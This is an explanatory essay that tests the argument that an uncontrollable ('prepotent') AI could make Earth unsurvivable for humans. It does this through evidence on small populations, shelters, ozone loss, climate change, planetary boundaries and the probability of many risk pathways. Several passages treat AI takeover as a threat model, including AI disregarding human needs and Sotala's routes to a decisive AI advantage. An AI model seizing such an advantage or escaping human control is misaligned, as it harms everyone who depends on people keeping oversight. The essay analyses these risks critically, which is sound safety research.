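Some people might survive a global famine by living on stored grain. A thousand people need about 220 tonnes of grain a year, and the world's stores hold hundreds of millions of tonnes. A group with access to these stores would lose its grain to spoilage long before it could eat it all. It might also be able to fish or grow food under artificial light. Famine on this scale would be the worst disaster in history, but it would cause extinction only if every such group also died out.

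### Small populations

Estimates of how many survivors are enough depend on what the researcher includes. The conservation biologist Ian Franklin proposed in 1980 that an animal population needs an effective size of about 50 to avoid severe inbreeding in the short term, and about 500 to keep enough genetic variety in the long term. Effective size is the number of breeding individuals in an equivalent idealised population, and the real population is usually several times larger. Traill, Bradshaw and Brook (2007), in *Minimum viable population size*, compiled estimates for 212 species, most of them animals, and found a median of about 4,200 individuals. Marin and Beluffi (2018) simulated a spaceship crew on a voyage of more than 6,000 years and found that 98 people could be enough if they followed strict rules about who had children with whom.

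Even the larger of these figures is tiny compared with the present population of more than eight billion. A catastrophe that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave over 800,000. But if they were scattered in groups of twenty that could not reach one another, most of the groups would probably die out.

There is some evidence that human ancestors once came through such a period. Hu, Hao and colleagues (2023) inferred from the DNA of living people that the ancestral population fell to about 1,300 breeding individuals around 900,000 years ago and stayed that small for more than 100,000 years. Other geneticists dispute the method. Even if the result is correct, those ancestors lived on a planet that supplied their air, water and food. The estimates for animals also assume these supplies, and the simulation assumes that the spaceship never breaks down. All of these studies show how few people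 can sustain the species in survivable conditions, but they give no reason to expect anyone to survive the loss of those conditions.

### Shelters and machines

A naked person at rest begins to feel cold at an air temperature of about 25 °C, yet people have lived in the Arctic for thousands of years with clothes, fire and houses. *Simplicity lacks robustness when projecting heat-health outcomes in a changing climate* argues that a wet-bulb limit can exaggerate the danger of heat as well as understate it, because people use technology to protect themselves from harsh climates. Crews have lived in orbit continuously since November 2000. Nuclear submarines make oxygen from seawater and remove carbon dioxide from the air, and can stay underwater until the food runs out.

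On this view, Critch and Krueger's list describes what a human body needs, which is different from what the planet must provide. If the air outside contained too much carbon dioxide, people could filter it. If the climate became too hot, they could cool their buildings or move towards the poles. Almost any damaged Earth would be easier to live on than Mars, since it would still have gravity, water, some atmosphere and the remains of cities.

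But people must be able to build, power and supply the equipment. Sherwood and Huber doubt that air conditioning could protect most of humanity from extreme heat. It would need far more electricity, and a power failure would become deadly. It would also be too expensive for billions of people and would not protect outdoor workers, most livestock or the rest of nature. Submarines return to port for food, and the space station depends on regular deliveries from Earth, where the air is still breathable and crops still grow.

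The best-known attempt to live without supplies from outside was Biosphere 2, a sealed complex of greenhouses in Arizona. Eight people moved in in 1991, planning to live for two years on the air and food it produced. Microbes in the rich soil used up oxygen faster than the plants replaced it, and the concrete absorbed much of the resulting carbon dioxide, which the plants could have turned back into oxygen. After 16 months the oxygen level had fallen from 21 to about 14 per cent, and the managers had oxygen pumped in from outside. The crew were also hungry much of the time. This was a single experiment, and a later design would presumably avoid the same mistakes, but it shows how hard it is to replace what the Earth provides.

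The human fragility argument depends most on how long the emergency lasts. After a volcanic winter or a nuclear war, people in a shelter could live on stores until the sky cleared. Prepotent AI would by definition cause a change that people could not reverse, and if the changes kept compounding, conditions outside would get worse every year. A shelter would then have to last indefinitely. Its inhabitants would need to make their own filters, pumps, medicines and eventually electronics, all of which now come from a world economy with billions of workers. Nobody knows the smallest population that could do this, but it must be much larger than the 98 people in the spaceship simulation, who started with a working ship.

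Technology therefore makes humanity much more likely to survive a partial or temporary failure of these prerequisites than the list alone suggests. It protects less against a permanent, worldwide failure, particularly if the AI's activities also take away the energy and materials that the shelters need.

### Failures everywhere at once

Some prerequisites could fail worldwide within a short time because the atmosphere mixes. A gas that stays in the air for years spreads around the globe in a year or two, so no country could keep its own supply of oxygen or escape a lasting rise in carbon dioxide or some other poisonous gas. A loss of oxygen would harm people in high mountains first and people at sea level last. A lasting layer of particles in the upper atmosphere could reduce sunlight, and therefore harvests, almost everywhere.

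Heat, a lack of safe drinking water, and radiation usually become deadly region by region. Polar coasts and high plateaus are cooler than the humid tropics, and even in Sherwood and Huber's simulation of a planet about 12 °C warmer, wet-bulb temperatures peak above 35 °C only in certain regions, though Siberia becomes more oppressive than the tropics are today. Fallout and most chemical spills are worst near their source, and a drought in one place often coincides with normal rain in another. Any of these dangers could become global, but that would take a much larger change than the one that first kills people somewhere.

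The atmosphere contains so much oxygen that halving it would take an enormous effort. Carbon dioxide is a trace gas, so its level is easier to multiply, but heat would probably make large regions uninhabitable before the gas poisoned anybody directly. To reach 1 per cent of the air, carbon dioxide would have to double about four and a half times from its present level. Sherwood and Huber cite an expected warming of 1.9 to 4.5 °C for each doubling, or very roughly 9 to 20 °C in total.

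## Have human side effects on the Earth ever threatened the species?

Critch and Krueger argue that the events of the past century make it clear that people could wipe themselves out as a side effect of changing the Earth, and that AI will make such changes faster and more varied. They give no example or source for this, although earlier in their report they list climate change among the ways people could cause their own extinction. The two best documented global side effects are global warming, which people are still causing, and damage to the ozone layer, which they have largely stopped causing.

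### How chlorofluorocarbons destroy ozone

Ozone is a molecule made of three oxygen atoms. Most of it is in the stratosphere, roughly 15 to 35 km up, where it absorbs most of the Sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. If all the ozone overhead were compressed to sea-level pressure, it would form a layer about 3 millimetres thick. Scientists measure the amount of ozone in Dobson units, and 100 units correspond to one millimetre.

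Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. Manufacturers introduced them around 1930 as refrigerants, because they neither burn nor poison people, and later used them in spray cans, foams and cleaning fluids. Their stability made them safe in kitchens, but it also allows them to reach the ozone layer:

1. CFCs hardly react with anything in the lower atmosphere and do not wash out in rain, so over several years the winds carry them into the stratosphere.
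2. Above about 25 km, ultraviolet light breaks them up and frees chlorine atoms. F. Sherwood Rowland, one of the chemists who discovered the danger, explained how such light breaks molecules apart in his *Nobel Lecture in Chemistry* (1995).
3. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from ozone: Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂.
4. The resulting chlorine monoxide meets a loose oxygen atom and gives up its own: ClO + O → Cl + O₂.

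The chlorine atom can then react again. It can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules before it forms a less reactive compound, such as hydrogen chloride.

The process is much faster over Antarctica. In the winter darkness, the stratosphere becomes cold enough for thin clouds to form. The less reactive compounds combine on the surfaces of the cloud particles and release chlorine gas, which spring sunlight splits into atoms. So much chlorine monoxide then builds up that its molecules react with one another, which frees their chlorine without needing loose oxygen atoms. Within weeks, these reactions destroy almost all the ozone in a layer several kilometres deep.

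A fairly small industry damaged the ozone layer. According to Müller, Bengtsson and colleagues (2025), in *Paul J. Crutzen*, the world consumed about 650,000 tonnes of the two main CFCs a year between 1976 and 1986. Two of the largest ore carriers could have held a year's supply. People were emitting about 30,000 times that weight of carbon dioxide each year.

### How people found the damage

In the Environment & Society Portal's *A huge variety of possibilities*, Paul Crutzen recalled that before about 1970 scientists generally felt that "nature is so big and humankind so small". Crutzen, who shared the 1995 Nobel Prize with Rowland and Mario Molina, had found that nitrogen oxides destroy ozone. He and others then worried that planned large fleets of supersonic aircraft would release these gases straight into the stratosphere. The fleets were never built, mainly because they would have cost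 too much.

Scientists were slower to suspect CFCs. In 1973 James Lovelock and his colleagues reported that the atmosphere still held nearly all of the two main CFCs ever produced. They wanted to use the gases to study how air moves, and wrote that their presence "constitutes no conceivable hazard". *(R)Evolution of Refrigerants*, a history of these chemicals, describes what happened next. In 1974 Molina and Rowland proposed that CFCs would break up in the stratosphere and destroy ozone. The United States banned them as spray-can propellants in 1978. In 1982 the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that production at the 1977 rate would eventually reduce the world's ozone by 5 to 7 per cent, and the public lost interest.

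In 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin reported that springtime ozone over Halley, a British research station in Antarctica, had fallen by more than a third. Scientists had warned of ozone loss eleven years earlier, but nobody had predicted that it would be this large or appear there, because the earlier calculations left out reactions on cloud particles. A NASA satellite had also measured the very low values, but the data-processing software had flagged them as probable errors. Crutzen called the ozone hole the greatest surprise in atmospheric chemistry, since ozone had almost vanished where scientists least expected it.

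Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. At first it required them only to halve their use of the main CFCs, but later amendments required rich countries to stop almost entirely by 1996 and other countries by 2010. Richard Stolarski, a NASA scientist, told NASA Earth Observatory that he had not expected the treaty to work as well as it has. The problem was easier to solve than most because a few companies made most of the CFCs, they could develop substitutes, and the change cost consumers little.

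The ozone layer is recovering slowly because nobody can remove the CFCs already in the air. The United Nations' 2022 scientific assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world and around 2066 over Antarctica. Compliance with the ban also needs monitoring. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and his colleagues found that emissions of one banned CFC had begun to rise again. Other scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China, and within a few years emissions had fallen.

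### What would have happened without the treaty

*What would have happened to the ozone layer* (Newman, Oman and colleagues, 2009) simulated a world in which nobody regulated ozone-depleting chemicals and their production grew by 3 per cent a year. In the simulation, ozone fell 17 per cent below its 1980 level by 2020 and 67 per cent below it by 2065. The ozone holes over the poles lasted all year. By 2060 the ultraviolet radiation that causes sunburn had more than doubled in the northern mid-latitudes in summer.

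Their result for the tropics matters most for Critch and Krueger's claim about compounding change. In their model, ozone in the tropical lower stratosphere stayed constant until about 2053, then fell almost to zero within five years. Stronger upward currents had gradually cooled the air there until the kind of reactions that destroy ozone over Antarctica began. Someone measuring ozone only at that height in the tropics would have had almost no warning. This was a single model, but *Quantifying the ozone and ultraviolet benefits already achieved by the Montreal Protocol* (2015) describes others in which uncontrolled emissions also lead to very large ozone losses later in the century.

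Without the Montreal Protocol, the damage would have spread to the climate. Young, Harper and colleagues (2021), in *The Montreal Protocol protects the terrestrial carbon sink*, combined models of ozone, climate, plants and the carbon cycle. Ultraviolet radiation slows the growth of plants, which then absorb less carbon dioxide. By 2080 to 2099, plants and soils would have held 325 to 690 billion tonnes less carbon than with the treaty. That would have left an extra 115 to 235 parts per million of carbon dioxide in the air and warmed the planet by another 0.5 to 1 °C. The ranges are wide because it is uncertain how badly ultraviolet radiation harms plants. CFCs are also strong greenhouse gases, and Lancaster University's *Scientists reveal how landmark CFC ban gave planet fighting chance* puts the total extra warming at 2.5 °C.

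Paul Young told Eos, a magazine of the American Geophysical Union, that plants at the end of the simulation were taking up only 15 per cent as much carbon as in the world with the treaty. This figure is for net uptake, the difference between growth and decay, which can fall almost to zero while plants still grow. The models did not simulate harvests, so the drop does not show that agriculture would end.

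Some people feared extinction at the time. The biologist Elizabeth Hadly (2018), in *Making America great again requires acting on scientific knowledge*, remembers reading in *The New Yorker* at age 15 that CFCs raised "the possibility of end to life on earth". The simulations do not support that fear. Twice the usual summer radiation of the mid-latitudes is roughly what the high Andean plateau receives today, and millions of people live there. Skin cancer, eye disease and crop damage would have been far more common, and the tropics would have fared worse than the mid-latitudes, but people could have covered themselves and grown some food under glass. They could also have stopped making CFCs at any point. In Advanced Science News' *Landmark CFC ban gave planet fighting chance against global warming*, Young hoped that the world "never would have reached" the catastrophe he had simulated. Prepotent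 AI would take away people's ability to stop. The simulations are therefore a fair picture of a compounding change that nobody can halt, and this one would still probably have left survivors in 2065.

Luck may have mattered more than foresight in limiting damage to the ozone layer. In *My Life with O3, NOx and Other YZOxs* (1995), his Nobel lecture, Crutzen considered what would have happened if the chemical industry had developed bromine compounds instead of chlorine compounds. Bromine destroys far more ozone per atom (almost 100 times as much by his estimate, about 60 times by later assessments) because its less reactive compounds break up easily and release it again. Crutzen thought that a catastrophic ozone hole would have appeared everywhere and in every season during the 1970s, probably before scientists knew enough to identify the cause. Manufacturers had a commercial reason to prefer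 chlorine, which is much more abundant, but nobody chose it to protect the ozone layer. People might have survived such a hole, but how they would have coped is a guess.

### Could climate change cause extinction?

Luke Kemp, Chi Xu and colleagues argued in *Climate Endgame* (2022) that scientists have neglected this question. They called warming of 3 °C or more by 2100 "extreme" and said the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations' climate science body, had paid it too little attention. They pointed out that climate change played a part in past mass extinctions and in the fall of some societies. Warming could also lead to wars or epidemics, and make it harder to recover from an unrelated disaster, such as a nuclear war. They called for research into these possibilities but did not estimate the probability of extinction.

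Matthew Burgess, Roger Pielke Jr. and Justin Ritchie replied in the same year that climate research already relies too heavily on scenarios with implausibly high emissions. Both complaints may be justified. Researchers have often simulated a very hot planet, but have much less often studied how many people would die on it and whether the survivors could recover. In most of Kemp and colleagues' examples, hunger and conflict cause societies to collapse, but Kemp and colleagues do not explain how that collapse would lead to extinction.

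In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance that climate change causes an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years at about 1 in 1,000. He gave 1 in 10 for AI that does not share human values. These figures are his own judgements, and they include catastrophes other than extinction, so his estimates for extinction alone cannot be higher. His climate estimate allows for undiscovered mechanisms because he found no known mechanism that would clearly be enough to cause such a catastrophe.

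The expected warming is well below the level at which heat alone would make large regions uninhabitable. The United Nations Environment Programme estimated in 2025 that current policies would lead to about 2.8 °C of warming by the end of the century, whereas in Sherwood and Huber's model even the most humid places don't exceed the theoretical limit of human heat tolerance until warming reaches about 7 °C. The estimate could be too low. The IPCC's 2021 assessment gave a very likely range of 2 to 5 °C of warming for each doubling of carbon dioxide, and there may be sudden changes that most models miss. Tapio Schneider and two colleagues (2019) simulated the low clouds that shade large areas of subtropical ocean. In the simulation, the clouds broke up above about 1,200 parts per million of carbon dioxide, almost three times the present level, and the planet warmed by a further 8 °C.

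Humans could not survive a runaway greenhouse. A planet normally radiates more heat to space as it warms, but a warmer atmosphere also holds more water vapour, which traps heat. Once the air is hot and wet enough, the planet can radiate no more than about 280 watts per square metre, however hot its surface becomes. If it absorbs more sunlight than that, it keeps heating until its oceans have evaporated. The Earth now absorbs about 240 watts per square metre, although a wetter atmosphere would absorb more.

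Colin Goldblatt and Andrew Watson (2012) judged that adding carbon dioxide was unlikely to cause a runaway greenhouse effect even in principle, though they warned that scientists understand hot, steamy atmospheres poorly. A year later, Goldblatt and other colleagues used better data on water vapour and found that it might be possible. Ramses Ramirez and colleagues (2014) interpreted that result as requiring about 100 times the present carbon dioxide, and their own cloud-free model produced no runaway at any concentration. A hundredfold increase would bring the gas to about 4 per cent of the air, which is immediately dangerous to breathe, so people would suffocate before the oceans evaporated.

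Max Popp and two colleagues (2016) simulated a planet covered entirely by ocean and found that about 1,500 parts per million of carbon dioxide was enough to tip the climate into a state with an average sea temperature above 57 °C. Removing the extra carbon dioxide did not always reverse the change. Burning most of the world's fossil fuels could produce such a concentration. But unlike the simulated planet, Earth has continents, and ocean currents that carry heat away from the tropics. Mammals also survived a hot period some 50 million years ago, when the concentration was probably well over 1,000 parts per million and the Sun was only slightly dimmer than it is today. Human extinction from burning fossil fuels is therefore hard to rule out, but little evidence supports it.

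### Planetary boundaries

Ozone loss and warming are two of many environmental changes that people are causing at the same time. In 2009, Johan Rockström and colleagues proposed a framework for tracking these changes. It covers nine processes that help keep the Earth in roughly the condition of the past 11,700 years, during which people developed farming and cities. Besides climate and ozone, these are the health of the biosphere, changes in land use, changes in fresh water, flows of nitrogen and phosphorus, ocean acidity, airborne particles, and "novel entities", which include synthetic chemicals and plastics.

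Scientists set a boundary by choosing something measurable, estimating the range in which the risk of serious damage begins to rise, and placing the boundary at the cautious end of that range. The climate boundary is 350 parts per million of carbon dioxide, at the bottom of a range that extends to 450. *Towards defining an environmental investment universe within planetary boundaries* gives the ozone boundary as 276 Dobson units, 5 per cent below the pre-industrial level of 290, and the 2018 world average as 283. That average is on the safe side of the boundary, although a hole still opens over Antarctica every spring.

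The 2025 *Planetary Health Check*, coordinated by the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, found that people had crossed seven of the nine planetary boundaries, all but those for ozone and for particles in the air. Rockström and colleagues had counted three in 2009, but the increase exaggerates how much the planet has changed, because they could not yet quantify some of the boundaries. The newest crossing, ocean acidification, was also very narrow. Its measure, an index of how easily sea creatures can build their shells, stood at 2.84, below the boundary of 2.86.

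Crossing one boundary can make it harder to stay within another. In the simulation by Young and colleagues, for example, ozone loss damages plants, which then absorb less carbon dioxide, and the planet warms. Steven Lade and colleagues (2020) estimated many such links and concluded that most amplify the damage people do directly. Solving one problem can also worsen another. The gases that first replaced CFCs in many refrigerators do not deplete the ozone layer, but they warm the climate, so governments agreed in 2016 to phase them down too.

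This seems to support Critch and Krueger's picture of many dangerous directions of change, but a planetary boundary is not a limit on human survival. Carbon dioxide passed its boundary of 350 parts per million around 1988, and the world's population has since grown from about 5 billion to more than 8 billion. Ted Nordhaus, Michael Shellenberger and Linus Blomqvist (2012) objected that most of the nine processes have no known global tipping point, so the harm from land use, for example, rises gradually and differs from place to place. José Montoya, Ian Donohue and Stuart Pimm (2018) made a similar objection to the boundary for biodiversity. Supporters of the framework reply that they always meant the boundaries as warnings of growing risk, not as thresholds. On that reading, seven crossed boundaries are little evidence of how likely extinction is, though they do show that people can disturb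 many global processes at once without intending to.

Chemicals are the part of the framework closest to the human fragility argument. In 2013 Linn Persson and colleagues proposed that a pollutant threatens the whole planet if it disrupts a vital process, nobody discovers the disruption until it is global or bound to become so, and people cannot readily reverse it. According to *Boundaries, Limits, Global Threats* (2026), CFCs meet these conditions, and so do PFASs, the extremely persistent "forever chemicals" in many waterproof and non-stick products. In at least these two cases, industry spread a substance around the world before anyone understood the consequences. Prepotent AI might release many more new compounds, faster than anyone could test them.

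### Species that people destroyed without meaning to

No global side effect of human activity has come close to ending humanity, but side effects have driven many other species extinct. Rob Cooke and colleagues (2023) estimated that about 1,400 bird species, roughly one in nine, have died out since the late Pleistocene, most of them because of people. Hunters killed off some, but many disappeared because people cleared their forests or brought rats, cats and pigs to their islands.

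People often didn't notice at first what was causing an extinction. Brown tree snakes reached Guam around the end of the Second World War, probably in military cargo, and wiped out nearly all the island's native forest birds. The trade in live amphibians helped spread a fungus that has probably killed off 90 species, according to Ben Scheele and colleagues (2019). The Bramble Cay melomys, a rodent that lived only on one low island off Australia, disappeared after seawater repeatedly flooded its habitat, probably because sea levels were rising.

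Most of these victims had small populations or lived in one small area, whereas people live on every continent and eat almost anything. Widespread, adaptable animals such as rats and crows have generally done well alongside humanity. This weakens the comparison, but abundance does not always protect a species. In the 1870s, swarms of Rocky Mountain locusts contained trillions of insects and devastated American farms. Farmers tried hard to kill them and failed, yet the last known living specimens date from 1902. The entomologist Jeffrey Lockwood argued that settlers wiped out the species by accident when they ploughed, irrigated and brought cattle into the few fertile river valleys it depended on between outbreaks.

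The locust had a narrow prerequisite that nobody knew about, and according to the human fragility argument, so do people in general. Humanity understands its own needs much better and can act on that knowledge while it still controls its surroundings. The birds of Guam could do nothing about the snakes, and in that respect they resemble people living under prepotent AI more closely than anyone who has lived through an environmental crisis so far.

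### Only survivors can inspect the record

Humanity's survival through two centuries of industry does not by itself show that the risk of extinction was low. If some side effect had killed everyone in 1950, nobody would be alive to look back on it. Any species that examines its own history will find that it has survived, however dangerous that history was.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a century of industry has either a 90 per cent or a 1 per cent chance of ending the species, and that both possibilities seem equally likely at the start. If people survive the century, they should ordinarily multiply the odds of the dangerous possibility by 0.10 / 0.99, which makes it about a tenth as likely as the safe one. But if they must ignore their survival because they could not have observed anything else, the odds stay equal.

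Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom (2010) argued that people who rely on the record of past disasters will underestimate the frequency of those that would have prevented them from existing, such as very large asteroid impacts. They called this problem the "anthropic shadow". Teruji Thomas (2024) argued that there is no such shadow, and that people should treat their survival like any other evidence. An example from the philosopher John Leslie supports Thomas's view. A prisoner who finds himself alive after fifty marksmen have fired at him should suspect that they missed on purpose, even though he could not have noticed his own death. Philosophers have not settled the matter.

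Some of the evidence does not depend on who is right. No side effect has killed a tenth of humanity, let alone half, and a disaster of that size would have left plenty of witnesses. If industry had often come close to ending the species, people should have seen some of these smaller disasters, unless environmental damage kills either hardly anyone or everyone. Nothing in the history of ozone or climate suggests that it works that way.

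The record is still very short. Critch and Krueger use Laplace's rule of succession, which gives an event that has not happened in n trials a probability of 1 / (n + 2) in the next one. After 100 centuries without a natural extinction, the probability for the coming century is 1/102, or about 1 per cent. They call the calculation naive and the figure an upper estimate. The same rule gives 1/4 after two centuries of industry. That figure would be the same whatever industry had made, so it is no reason to expect extinction from pollution, but it does show that two centuries without extinction are weak evidence of safety. The rule also assumes that the next century will resemble the last two, in which people ran the factories and could decide to stop making CFCs once they learned what CFCs were doing.

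## When do many unlikely pathways make one outcome likely?

The fifth step of the human fragility argument is that each pathway to an unsurvivable Earth is unlikely, but the chance that at least one comes about is much higher. Critch and Krueger give no numbers for this step, but invented numbers can illustrate when it holds. Whether it holds depends mostly on how the pathways are related.

Suppose that prepotent AI already exists and that n pathways could each make the Earth unsurvivable, with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ. People escape the first pathway with probability 1 − p₁. If the pathways are independent, which means that news about one would not change anybody's estimate of the others, the chances of escape multiply. The chance of at least one disaster is whatever remains:

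1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

If 20 independent pathways each have a 3 per cent chance of leading to disaster, the chance that none does is 0.97²⁰, or about 54 per cent. The chance that at least one does is therefore about 46 per cent.

The combined probability of many unlikely pathways can still be small. Twenty pathways with a probability of one in a million each give a total of only about 20 in a million. A 50 per cent chance of disaster would require 23 independent pathways at 3 per cent each, 69 at 1 per cent or 693 at 0.1 per cent. Critch and Krueger name seven physical conditions, from oxygen to food. If each could fail in only one way, independently of the others, each failure would need a probability of about 9 per cent for the total to reach 50 per cent.

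A longer list of possible causes adds danger only if each new entry adds some probability of its own. This weakens the possible reply that most of the conditions for human survival can fail in many ways, since thousands of different compounds could poison the air. If there is a 3 per cent chance that some chemical makes the air unbreathable, naming a hundred chemicals only divides that 3 per cent among them.

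### If the pathways are not independent

Even if nobody knows how the pathways are related, their individual probabilities set limits on the total. The chance of at least one cannot be lower than the chance of the likeliest pathway, because whenever that pathway happens, at least one has happened. For the upper limit, take two pathways, A and B:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B).

Subtracting the last term corrects for double-counting the futures that contain both pathways. That term cannot be negative, so the total is at most P(A) + P(B). Each further pathway likewise adds at most its own probability, so the chance of at least one pathway occurring cannot exceed the sum of their separate chances (Boole's inequality).

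If 20 pathways each have a 3 per cent chance of occurring, the chance that at least one occurs can be anywhere from 3 to 60 per cent. It is 3 per cent if the pathways always occur together, for example because all of them begin once the AI's industry reaches a certain size. It is 60 per cent if no two can occur together. Someone who knows only that there are 20 unlikely pathways cannot tell whether disaster is improbable or more likely than not.

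A few pathways exclude one another, since the Earth cannot freeze and overheat at the same time. But most would probably tend to occur together, because they depend on how much industry the AI runs and whether anything limits its waste. The probability that at least one occurs is therefore likely to be lower than the formula for independent pathways suggests.

### A common cause

Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the AI disregards human needs. If it does, each of the 20 pathways has a 30 per cent chance, independently of the rest, and if it does not, none of them happens. Each pathway still has an overall probability of 0.1 × 0.3, or 3 per cent. But the chance of at least one is now

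0.1 × (1 − 0.7²⁰) ≈ 0.1 × 0.999 ≈ 10 per cent.

The table compares this case with the others as the number of pathways grows.

| Pathways at 3% each | Lowest possible total | Common cause | Independent | Highest possible total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 3.0% | 3.0% | 3% |
| 5 | 3% | 8.3% | 14.1% | 15% |
| 10 | 3% | 9.7% | 26.3% | 30% |
| 20 | 3% | 10.0% | 45.6% | 60% |
| 50 | 3% | 10.0% | 78.2% | 100% |
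| 100 | 3% | 10.0% | 95.2% | 100% |

With the common cause, the total can never exceed 10 per cent, and adding pathways beyond about ten barely changes it. The common cause also affects which precautions would reduce the danger most. Closing off ten of the 20 pathways would reduce the total from 46 to 26 per cent if the pathways are independent, but only from 10 to 9.7 per cent if they share the common cause. In the second case, halving the chance that the AI disregards human needs would reduce the total from 10 to 5 per cent.

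The chance that at least one pathway occurs can be high even when the pathways share a common cause. If the AI has a 90 per cent chance of disregarding human needs, and each pathway then has about a 3.3 per cent chance of occurring, the overall chance of each pathway is still 3 per cent, but the chance of at least one is about 44 per cent.

The human fragility argument also applies only if nobody has tried to make the AI safe. If the lack of safety effort alone made disregard for human needs nearly certain, the relevant figure in the first example would be the 99.9 per cent chance of disaster given disregard. The argument therefore depends heavily on how likely disregard is without any safety effort, which cannot be inferred from the number of things people need. That number does affect how deadly disregard would be. In this example, disregard would lead to extinction 30 per cent of the time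 with one pathway and almost always with 20.

### Small risks over a long time

The same formula applies to a risk that recurs every year. If the risk stays at 0.5 per cent a year, the chance of disaster is about 63 per cent over 200 years and approaches certainty over longer periods. If the risk starts at 0.5 per cent and falls by 5 per cent of its value each year, the yearly risks add up to at most 0.5 / 0.05, or 10 percentage points. By Boole's inequality, the overall chance of disaster cannot exceed that sum, and it levels off at about 9.5 per cent, even over a million years.

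But the yearly risk has to fall quickly enough to keep the total chance of disaster below 100 per cent. Suppose it is 1 in 201 in the first year, 1 in 202 in the second, and so on. This also starts at about 0.5 per cent and falls for ever, but the chance of disaster reaches 50 per cent after 200 years and 90 per cent after 1,800. When each year's risk is independent of the others, the total stays below 100 per cent only if the risks for all future years add up to a finite number.

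The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne argue in *AI Survival Stories* that the risk from AI will not fall in this way. They consider a period of a few thousand years, over which even small risks build up unless they are perfectly correlated. Even if AI helps people make AI safer, they argue, safety and danger will not increase at the same pace. Each new capability may bring a period in which the existing safeguards do not work, and enough of these periods could make destruction very likely even if people are safe most of the time. As an invented example, if one such period came every 50 years, with a 2 per cent chance of disaster each time, the chance of at least one disaster over 2,000 years would be about 55 per cent.

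This calculation again assumes independence. Suppose an AI has a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous, in which case it has a 5 per cent chance of destroying humanity each year, and is otherwise harmless. The risk in the first year is 0.5 per cent, as before, but over 200 years it adds up to only about 10 per cent. A dangerous AI would almost certainly have caused the disaster by then, so people who were still alive could be nearly sure that theirs was harmless. Even an imperfect correlation between years can make a large difference. Cappelen and colleagues' assumption is more reasonable if each period brings a new system, because the safety of the old systems is then weaker evidence that the new one is safe. Prepotent AI could fit either description, depending on whether it keeps changing after people have lost control of it.

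### When one change makes the next more likely

Critch and Krueger also rely on changes that compound over time, meaning that each change makes the following ones larger or more likely. Repeating the same risk every year is not compounding in the strict sense, because one year's outcome does not affect the next year's.

Suppose people could survive a much hotter climate, a worldwide crop failure or an energy shortage in their shelters, but not all three together. If each has a 10 per cent chance and they are independent, the chance of all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 per cent. Now suppose a hotter climate raises the chance of crop failure to 40 per cent, and the two together raise the chance of an energy shortage to 80 per cent. The chance of all three is then at least 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 3.2 per cent, which is 32 times as high.

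If any one change is enough to kill everybody, it does not matter whether that change would have made others more likely, because nobody would be left to suffer them. With two such changes, each with a 10 per cent chance of happening, people escape both with probability 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 per cent. Compounding therefore matters for changes that people could survive one at a time. For changes that are fatal by themselves, the relevant figure is the chance that at least one happens. Critch and Krueger use both ideas in the same paragraph. Compounding may be the more important idea, since people could probably survive many partial or temporary losses of what they need.

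In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) applies a similar idea to society as a whole. She contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, such as a takeover by an uncontrollable superintelligence, with an "accumulative" one, in which smaller, interconnected disruptions gradually cross critical thresholds. In a commentary on *AI Survival Stories*, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh used this distinction to point out that accumulative risks are hard to handle with the precautionary principle, the rule that people should avoid policies that are likely enough to cause very serious harm. If no single development in AI raises the danger by much, the principle may never give anyone a reason to stop.

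Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reply to critics that their framework can include accumulative risks because it covers such a long period. If fairly weak AI systems caused extinction over several centuries, they would count as powerful enough to be dangerous. This allows for the scenario but doesn't give a way to estimate how much each disruption adds to the chance of the next.

### How people misjudge these chances

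Psychologists have found that people tend to underestimate the chance that at least one of several possible events will happen. Maya Bar-Hillel (1973) let people choose between two gambles. In one, they won if they drew a red marble from a bag in which half the marbles were red. In the other, only a tenth of the marbles were red, but people drew seven times, putting the marble back after each draw, and won if they drew red at least once. Most preferred the single draw, which had a 50 per cent chance of winning, to the seven draws, which had a 52 per cent chance.

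Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1974) explained this as anchoring. People start from the 10 per cent chance of success on one try and do not adjust it upwards enough. Tversky and Kahneman concluded that people will underestimate how often complex systems fail, which is very close to Critch and Krueger's conclusion. A nuclear reactor or a human body stops working if any essential part fails, so with enough parts, failure can be likely even when each part is reliable. Critch and Krueger quote Jason Matheny (2007), who wrote that people may not be good at grasping very small probabilities over long periods.

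But people also tend to overestimate a total when they judge its parts separately. Tversky and Derek Koehler (1994) asked students about causes of death in the United States. Those who judged natural causes as a whole gave them an average of 58 per cent. Others judged heart disease, cancer and all other natural causes separately, and their average answers added up to 73 per cent. For unnatural causes, the figure rose from 32 to 53 per cent. Naming a possibility seems to bring it to mind and make it look more likely.

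These findings are compatible because the tasks were different. Bar-Hillel told people how many marbles were red, so their only possible error was in combining the chances. Tversky and Koehler's students had to guess the chances. Nobody knows the probability of any pathway from prepotent AI to an unsurvivable Earth, so anyone who lists the pathways and guesses a figure for each is more likely to overestimate the total, as the students did. A reader who sees only that each pathway is unlikely, and never tries to combine them, may underestimate it.

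### Stages and alternatives

Writers on AI have disagreed about which of these errors is more common. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* distinguishes disasters that require several conditions together (conjunctive) from those that any one of several conditions could cause (disjunctive). Adding a condition can only lower the probability in a conjunctive model and can only raise it in a disjunctive one. Real disasters often combine both patterns.

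In *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, Sotala (2016) responded to critics who said that AI could threaten humanity only through a long series of necessary steps. He listed four ways AI might gain a decisive advantage. First, cheap computers might already be plentiful when somebody discovers how to run general intelligence on them. Second, intelligent machines might design ever faster machines. Third, they might design ever more intelligent ones. Fourth, companies might gradually hand over so much work to AI systems that the systems end up running large parts of society. Any one of these routes could be enough, so people would have to deal with all of them.

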